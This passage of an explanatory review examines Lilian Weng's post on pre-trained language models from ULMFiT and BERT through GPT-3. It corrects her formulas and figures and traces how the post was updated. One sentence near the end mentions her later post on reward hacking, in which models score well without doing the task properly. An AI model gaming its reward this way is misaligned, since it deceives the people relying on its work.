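ULMFiT misclassified 4.6% of the film reviews, compared with 5.9% for the best earlier method. In a separate test on validation reviews, training all layers at once and at the same rate gave an error of 6.87%. Gradual unfreezing alone reduced it to 6.37%, layer-wise rates alone to 5.57%, and all the techniques together to 5.00%. Gradual unfreezing alone made no difference on two other datasets. Omitting the Wikipedia stage did more harm when there was less task data. It raised the error on film reviews only from 5.00% to 5.63%, but nearly doubled the error on a set of 5,500 short questions, from 5.69% to 10.67%.

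GPT, which OpenAI released in June 2018, applies the same approach to a Transformer decoder. To classify a text, it takes the top layer's vector $h$ for the last token and multiplies it by a new weight matrix $W_y$:

$$P(y\mid x)=\text{softmax}(h\,W_y)$$

The vector has 768 numbers, so a task with two labels needs only 1,536 new ones, on top of roughly 110 million pre-trained. For a task that involves two texts, GPT joins them with a separator token, so the network's design stays the same. During fine-tuning the model also continues to predict the next token, and training minimizes a combined loss:

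$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum\log P(y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\sum_i\log p(x_i\mid x_{i-k},\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The first sum runs over the labelled examples and the second over their tokens. The context length is $k$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second part. Weng's version lacks the first minus sign, so read literally, it would train the model to make the correct label less likely. She justifies the second part by saying that it speeds up training and that researchers expect it to help the model with new examples.

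She also writes that GPT expanded language modelling "to a much larger scale" than ELMo, but it didn't use more training text. GPT was trained on about 800 million words of books, and ELMo on a benchmark of about a billion words. The difference was that the books contain long continuous passages, whereas the benchmark consists of shuffled sentences. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes continuous text as critical.

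On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, GPT averaged 75.1 over eight tasks, compared with 74.0 for the best earlier results and 71.0 for a system using ELMo. It beat the best earlier results on only four of the eight.

GPT's weakness is that it processes text only from left to right. In "I have an apple phone", its vector for "apple" can't reflect "phone", which comes later. The other sentence causes less trouble because "eating" comes before "apple". The weakness matters most in tasks that need a good vector for each word. It doesn't matter much for classifying a whole sentence, because the last token's vector can draw on everything before it.

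### BERT

ELMo processes the two sides of "apple" separately, with one LSTM for "I have an" and another for "phone", and joins their vectors only afterwards. Peters and colleagues trained the two directions together, with a shared input layer and a shared softmax, although Weng, like Devlin and colleagues, calls them "independently trained".

A language model with several layers cannot simply use the words on both sides of every position. When it predicts "apple", the second layer could copy the answer from the first layer's vector for "phone", which would already contain information about "apple". BERT avoids this with masked language modelling, which hides some of the words and predicts them from the rest. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of masked language modelling in which everything to the right is hidden.

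From 1,000 tokens of text, BERT's training program chooses 15%, or 150, at random for prediction. It replaces about 120 of these with a mask marker and about 15 with random tokens, and leaves about 15 unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at all 150 positions, and only these positions count towards the loss. If the program masked all 150, the model would learn to predict only at markers, which never occur in fine-tuning. Because it doesn't, any of the 880 tokens without a marker may be one that the model has to predict, and about 15 of them are probably wrong, so the model needs a useful vector for every token. Weng slightly overstates the case when she writes that the model has "no information" about which words the program replaced, since the 120 markers are in the model's input.

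BERT also learns next-sentence prediction. It receives two passages, and the second really follows the first half the time and comes from elsewhere in the corpus the other half. The model has to tell which. (RoBERTa, a retrained BERT from 2019, dropped this task.)

Fine-tuning BERT adds as little to the model as fine-tuning GPT does. To answer SQuAD questions, BERT learns two new vectors, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. It computes the dot product of each vector with every token's vector in the paragraph, and softmax turns the results into probabilities for where the answer starts and ends.

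The smaller version of BERT is the same size as GPT and averaged 79.6 on the eight GLUE tasks, against GPT's 75.1. It had also trained on four times as much text, so Devlin and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. They trained versions of this smaller model on the same data, with some parts removed:

| Training | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking and next-sentence prediction | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
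| Masking only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left to right | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Left to right, plus a new two-direction LSTM | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

The model judges whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI, whether a sentence answers a question in QNLI, whether two sentences mean the same in MRPC, and whether a film review is favourable in SST-2. The second and third rows differ only in the direction of the context. The left-to-right model is worse on every task, but by less than two points on three of them. The 9-point drop on MRPC is harder to interpret because the dataset is small and the researchers could not explain the result.

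On SQuAD the drop was 10.1 points. The new LSTM, added only for fine-tuning, recovered 7.1 of them. So most of the loss came from having no right-hand context when marking the answer, and only about 3 points came from left-to-right pre-training itself.

Weng quotes the paper as finding that the "bidirectional nature of our model is the single most important new contribution". The quotation comes from the introduction to the first version, of October 2018. When TOPBOTS, a website about applied AI, republished the post in April 2019, the reference list cited that version. Devlin and colleagues later revised the introduction, which now says only that they demonstrate the importance of bidirectional pre-training. The milder wording fits the table better. On QNLI, removing next-sentence prediction lowered the score by 3.5 points, and also removing right-hand context lowered it by only another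 0.6.

Recent work has weakened the case for masking throughout pre-training. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compared masking with next-token prediction on 100 billion tokens. Next-token prediction learned more from the same amount of data, trained more stably and gave better results on some tasks. Next-token prediction followed by masking also worked better than masking alone. A likely reason is that 1,000 tokens provide about 1,000 next-token predictions but only 150 masked ones. Devlin and colleagues had considered this objection and found that masking converged only slightly more slowly and outperformed next-token prediction almost immediately, though on a much smaller corpus.

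*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) applied the same idea to ModernBERT, an updated encoder that had already finished its pre-training. Training it on next-token prediction for a period and then returning to masking worked better than further masking alone. Both recipes end with masked training on two-sided context, so BERT's argument still holds for the finished encoder, but an encoder can learn much of what it needs from left-to-right prediction.

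### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, and Weng added it to the post the same day. Like GPT, it is a left-to-right model. It has 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. Users can give it a task by writing text for it to continue. To get a summary, they add "TL;DR:" after an article. To get a translation, they write a few English sentences with their translations, then a new English sentence and an equals sign. Weng calls all of this zero-shot, but her translation prompt contains two solved examples, which makes it few-shot.

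In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on CoQA, a set of conversations about documents. GPT-2 scored 55 F1 without training on the task, and equalled or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. Unlike BERT, GPT-2 can't use the words to the right of a given position, but those words don't exist yet when a model is generating text.

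GPT-2 can process any text because it starts from bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. Weng writes that the standard encoding, UTF-8, uses up to four bytes per character and so supports $2^{31}$ characters, but that figure belongs to an older design with up to six bytes per character. In a four-byte character, UTF-8 reserves 11 of the 32 bits to mark where characters begin and continue. The remaining 21 bits allow about 2.1 million combinations, and the Unicode standard limits the total further, to about 1.1 million.

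She adds that with bytes "we only need a vocabulary of size 256". Those 256 bytes can represent any text, but GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens because it combines bytes using byte pair encoding. This method repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. In "the kitten chased the moth", the most frequent pair within words is "t" and "h", which occurs three times. After that merge, "th" and "e" occur together twice, so "the" becomes a token. GPT-2's vocabulary consists of the 256 bytes, 50,000 tokens made by merging, and a marker for the end of a document.

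The merges greatly reduce the number of tokens in a text. The kitten sentence takes 26 tokens as bytes but only five with one token per word. Attention compares every token with every token, including itself, so 26 tokens require 676 comparisons and five require 25. GPT-2 also blocks most merges between letters and punctuation, so "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?" don't each take up a place in the vocabulary.

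## How the 2019 post was updated, and where it stands now

Weng keeps a dated log at the top of the 2019 post. Over its six entries, the post grew from five models to fourteen. The last column shows how many months passed between a model's first publication and its inclusion in the post.

| Update | Model | First published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | ULMFiT | January 2018 | 13 months |
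| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | none |
| 29 February 2020 | ALBERT | September 2019 | 5 months |
| 25 October 2020 | RoBERTa | July 2019 | 15 months |
| 13 December 2020 | T5 | October 2019 | 14 months |
| 30 December 2020 | GPT-3 | May 2020 | 7 months |
| 13 November 2021 | XLNet | June 2019 | 29 months |
| 13 November 2021 | BART | October 2019 | 25 months |
| 13 November 2021 | ELECTRA | March 2020 | 20 months |

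Weng put ALBERT directly after BERT, so it comes before the older GPT-2. From RoBERTa on, she added each new model at the end, so the last six sections are in the order she wrote them. XLNet follows GPT-3, although XLNet is eleven months older. It also comes three sections after RoBERTa, which was partly a response to XLNet. The models make more sense in the order their papers came out.

### XLNet and RoBERTa

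*Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) describes another weakness of BERT's masking, besides the mask marker's absence in fine-tuning. BERT predicts the hidden tokens independently of one another. Suppose that in the training text "I have an" continues with "apple phone" half the time and "orange juice" the other half. With both words hidden, the best BERT can do is give "apple" and "orange" a probability of 1/2 each, and the same for "phone" and "juice". "Apple juice" is then as likely as "apple phone".

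XLNet predicts one token after another, so the second prediction can use the first, but it does so in a random order. If the order is "phone", "have", "I", "apple", "an", the model predicts "apple" from words on both sides. The words keep their places in the sentence, and only the order of prediction changes. This creates a new difficulty, because the model no longer knows automatically which position comes next. XLNet therefore computes two vectors for each position. One contains the position without its word and serves to predict that word. The other contains both and helps to predict later ones. (Weng's label for the second vector mistakenly lists the word twice and omits the position.)

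Weng writes that XLNet generalizes the autoencoding method, her term for BERT's approach. *XLNet* (2019) instead describes the model as a generalized autoregressive method, which groups it with GPT. The paper's description is better, since XLNet still predicts each token from the ones before it in some order.

A month later, *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's network and masking but changed the training. It used ten times as much text and much larger batches, dropped next-sentence prediction, and always trained on long passages. The results for the larger models show how much each change added. The third column is the number of training steps multiplied by the number of passages per step.

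| Model | Training text | Passages processed | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | books and Wikipedia | 256 million | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| XLNet | books and Wikipedia | 256 million | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | books and Wikipedia | 800 million | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 800 million | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 |

Most of RoBERTa's gain over BERT came before the researchers added any text. But RoBERTa had already processed three times as many passages as BERT, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the recipe from that of more training. XLNet did about as well with BERT's number of passages. Among smaller models with equal training, XLNet also scored about a point higher than the retrained BERT on all four tests that Liu and colleagues list. BERT was clearly "significantly undertrained", as they put it, but XLNet's design seems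 to have helped a little too.

Weng misdescribes how RoBERTa masks text. She writes that it masks the text in 10 different ways over 40 passes through the data, but that was the original BERT's method. BERT's program prepared ten masked copies in advance, so each copy was used four times. In RoBERTa's training, new positions are masked every time. The change made little difference, raising scores by 0.4 points on two tests and lowering them by 0.3 on a third.

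Unlike Devlin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that dropping next-sentence prediction did no harm and sometimes helped. They suggest that Devlin and colleagues' experiment may have removed the task but still fed the model pairs of passages, which would have left it with shorter stretches of continuous text.

### ALBERT

BERT's embedding table has as many numbers per token as the network's later layers use for each position. In the larger BERT that is 1,024, so a vocabulary of 30,000 takes up 30.7 million parameters. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, reasoned that an embedding contains no context and needs less room than a contextual vector. They gave each token only 128 numbers and added a matrix that expands these to 1,024:

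$$30{,}000\times128+128\times1{,}024\approx 4.0\text{ million}$$

This saves nearly 27 million parameters. The whole model shrinks from 334 million parameters to 18 million, and almost all of the remaining saving comes from a second change, sharing one set of parameters across the 24 layers.

Weng reports that ALBERT has 18 times fewer parameters than a similar BERT and trains 1.7 times faster. Both figures are correct for that pair. The speed-up is much smaller than the reduction in parameters because the text still has to pass through 24 layers. She leaves out that ALBERT's best scores, which were much better than BERT's, came from a different version with 235 million parameters and vectors of 4,096 numbers. She also leaves out that this version processed training data about three times more slowly than the larger BERT.

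ALBERT also replaces next-sentence prediction with sentence-order prediction, in which the model sees two consecutive passages and has to tell whether they are in their original order. In BERT's task, the wrong passage comes from another document, so the model can often detect it from the change of topic. Lan and colleagues found that a model trained on BERT's task did no better than chance at telling the order of two passages.

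### T5 and BART

BERT and GPT need a small new output layer for each kind of task. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) removed that layer by framing every task as turning input text into output text. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the paper's model, T5, has to write "Das ist gut." Given two sentences of which the first implies the second, it has to write "entailment". T5 uses both the encoder and the decoder of the Transformer. Pre-training hides 15% of the tokens, in runs that average three tokens, and the decoder writes out the missing runs.

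Weng writes that the researchers fine-tuned T5 through "adapter layers" or "gradual unfreezing", and that both update only some of the parameters. Raffel and colleagues tried these alternatives on a small version of T5 but adopted neither. An adapter is a small network added inside each layer, and fine-tuning changes only the adapters and a few scaling parameters. Gradual unfreezing is ULMFiT's method, and by the end of it every layer is being trained. SuperGLUE, which appears in the table, is a harder successor to GLUE.

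| Fine-tuning method | GLUE | SuperGLUE | English–French translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 83.3 | 71.4 | 39.8 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 82.5 | 70.8 | 39.0 |
| Adapters (512 units wide) | 81.5 | 64.3 | 34.0 |

Training all the parameters worked best, and the researchers used this approach for the final models. The largest, with 11 billion parameters, helped them set records on 18 of 24 tasks. Weng rightly describes the paper, however, as mainly a survey of methods, and she recommends it to readers who want to train a model from scratch.

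BART, which Lewis and colleagues published in the same month, also pairs an encoder with a decoder. In training, the encoder processes a damaged passage and the decoder writes out the whole original, whereas T5's decoder writes only the missing parts. Weng reports that the best results came from combining two kinds of damage, shuffling the sentences and replacing a run of words with a single marker. In "the kitten chased the moth", one marker might replace "chased the", so the model also has to predict how many words are missing. She adds that an encoder that uses context on both sides of each word was crucial for SQuAD, which agrees with BERT's results. Plain left-to-right models did best on ELI5, a set of questions that need long written answers.

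### ELECTRA

BERT learns to predict only 15% of its tokens, while ELECTRA, which Clark and colleagues published in March 2020, learns from all of them. A small network, the generator, fills the masked positions with plausible words. It might turn "the kitten drank the milk" into "the kitten spilled the milk". The main network, the discriminator, then predicts whether each token is the original. After pre-training, the researchers discard the generator and fine-tune the discriminator. Weng explains the procedure and calls it efficient, but she doesn't mention that the discriminator learns from every token, which is the main reason for the efficiency.

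Her formula for the discriminator's loss has an extra logarithm. If $D$ is the probability that a token is the original, the loss for a replaced token should be $-\log(1-D)$, but she writes $-\log(1-\log D)$. The correct loss falls to 0 as $D$ approaches 0 and the model becomes certain the token is a replacement. Weng's version has no lower limit, so a model could keep reducing its loss forever on tokens it already classifies correctly.

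### GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI used GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. As with GPT-2, users give the model a task in a prompt, often with a few solved examples. The examples don't change its parameters, so they affect its output only while they remain in the prompt. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes one-shot use, with a single example, from zero-shot and few-shot use.

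According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the ability to do new tasks this way was mostly absent in GPT-2. GPT-3's average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose faster with several examples than with none. It beat the best fine-tuned models on some tasks, but not on SuperGLUE or SQuAD 2.0. GPT-3 has 16 times as many parameters as the largest T5, but OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, less than a third as many as T5 was trained on.

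Weng calls GPT-3 "10x larger than GPT-2 (1.5B)". With 175 billion parameters, it is about 117 times as large. The slip probably comes from the GPT-3 paper's abstract, which gives the model ten times as many parameters as "any previous non-sparse language model". By May 2020 the largest of those was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, rather than GPT-2. Weng also writes that all the evaluations were few-shot, but OpenAI also reported zero-shot and one-shot results.

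### The two summary tables

In November 2021, Weng cut the spring 2019 version of the post's closing table to two columns, the base model and the pre-training task. The table below gives her new entries in shortened form and restores what she removed in the last column.

| Model | Base model | Pre-training task | Use on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | lighter BERT | masking, sentence order | fine-tuning |
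| RoBERTa | BERT | masking with changing masks | fine-tuning |
| T5 | encoder and decoder | mixture of tasks in text form | fine-tuning |
| GPT-3 | decoder | next token | examples in the prompt |
| XLNet | BERT | permutations | fine-tuning |
| BART | BERT encoder, GPT decoder | restoring damaged text | fine-tuning |
| ELECTRA | BERT | replaced tokens | fine-tuning |

The change made sense for most of the new models. ALBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, BART and ELECTRA all learn from unlabelled text and need fine-tuning, so their rows would have looked almost the same under the old headings. The new column for pre-training tasks shows how they differ. Dropping the fine-tuning column also removed the mistaken entry for GPT-2.

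But GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 now have identical rows, which list a Transformer decoder and next token prediction, even though the most important difference between them is that users fine-tune the first and prompt the other two. The new table also no longer shows that CoVe and ELMo only supply vectors to another model, although the move away from that approach is the main argument of the post. Weng also wrongly lists XLNet's base model as the same as BERT's. She explains in the text that XLNet uses the design of Transformer-XL, which reuses vectors from the previous passage.

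### Additions and rewrites

Weng handled a similar post, "The Transformer Family" (April 2020), differently. It covered variants of the Transformer. In January 2023 she published "The Transformer Family Version 2.0" as a separate post, with a new structure and many improved sections, at about twice the length. She left the old post online with a note directing readers to the new one. She also removed a section from a 2019 post on self-supervised learning after writing a fuller post on its subject, and logged a correction to her use of the term "self-attention" in a 2018 post.

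Apart from the new summary table, the log of "Generalized Language Models" records only additions, not corrections. Readers who already had a link could find everything in one place, but old statements stayed next to new ones. For example, the passage on GPT-2 still describes a performance gap in "current" byte-level models, which was Weng's judgement in February 2019. RoBERTa and GPT-3, which appear further down the page, also build their tokens from bytes.

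The 2017 post has no update log, and its code still needs Python 2. The blog has moved since 2017, and the code repository for its earlier address, *Lilian's Blog*, is marked "Deprecated now". The suggested citation at the end of the 2017 post gives the new address, so somebody has edited at least that line.

The best-documented reuse of the 2019 post is its republication by TOPBOTS, in four parts and with Weng's permission. The post's reference list had 15 entries then and has 22 now, one more for each of the seven models Weng added from 2020 on. The republication is evidence that an editor thought the post would help people who apply AI, but it doesn't show how many people read the post or learned from it.

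### After November 2021

The last update came a year before ChatGPT, and the post doesn't cover three methods that have since become standard. In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune a model on many tasks written as instructions, so that it can follow instructions for new tasks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which takes more computation with each use.

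Two of these, instruction tuning and written reasoning, have roots in models that the post does cover. Raffel and colleagues pre-trained a version of T5 on a mixture of tasks with one task left out, then fine-tuned it on that task. It scored 71.7 on SuperGLUE, about the same as the ordinary version's 71.4. Instruction tuning is meant to make that fine-tuning on the new task unnecessary. Written reasoning grew out of few-shot prompts. In chain-of-thought prompting, as *Dive into Deep Learning* explains, each example in the prompt includes the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Adding "Let's think step by step" also works fairly well, without any examples.

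Weng took up much of this in later posts. "Prompt Engineering" (March 2023) continues from GPT-3 and covers ways to steer a model without changing its parameters. It deals only with left-to-right models, which excludes BERT and its descendants. "LLM Powered Autonomous Agents" (June 2023) treats the prompt as a model's short-term memory. "Thinking about High-Quality Human Data" (February 2024) discusses the human judgements that RLHF depends on, and "Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning" (November 2024) covers models that find ways to score well without doing the task properly. "Why We Think" (May 2025) is about the reasoning a model does when it is used. None of her posts from 2023 to May 2025 has instruction tuning as its main subject.

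Lecture slides for 2026 from City University of Hong Kong place the same models in a longer timeline. The timeline runs from word2vec in 2013 through BERT, BART, T5 and GPT-3 to preference alignment in 2022 and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2024 and 2025. Weng's two posts together cover the part up to 2020.

Most of today's chat models would fit in the same row of the 2021 table as GPT, as Transformer decoders trained on next token prediction. Besides scale, they differ from GPT-3 mainly in the training that follows pre-training, and the 2021 table has no column for that. The columns Weng removed from the 2019 table would be more useful here, because they would record that chat models are fine-tuned. But developers fine-tune a chat model once for all users and tasks, whereas the company with 2,000 film reviews had to fine-tune a model for its own purpose. BERT's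 row is also still in use, since researchers continue to improve encoders such as ModernBERT.
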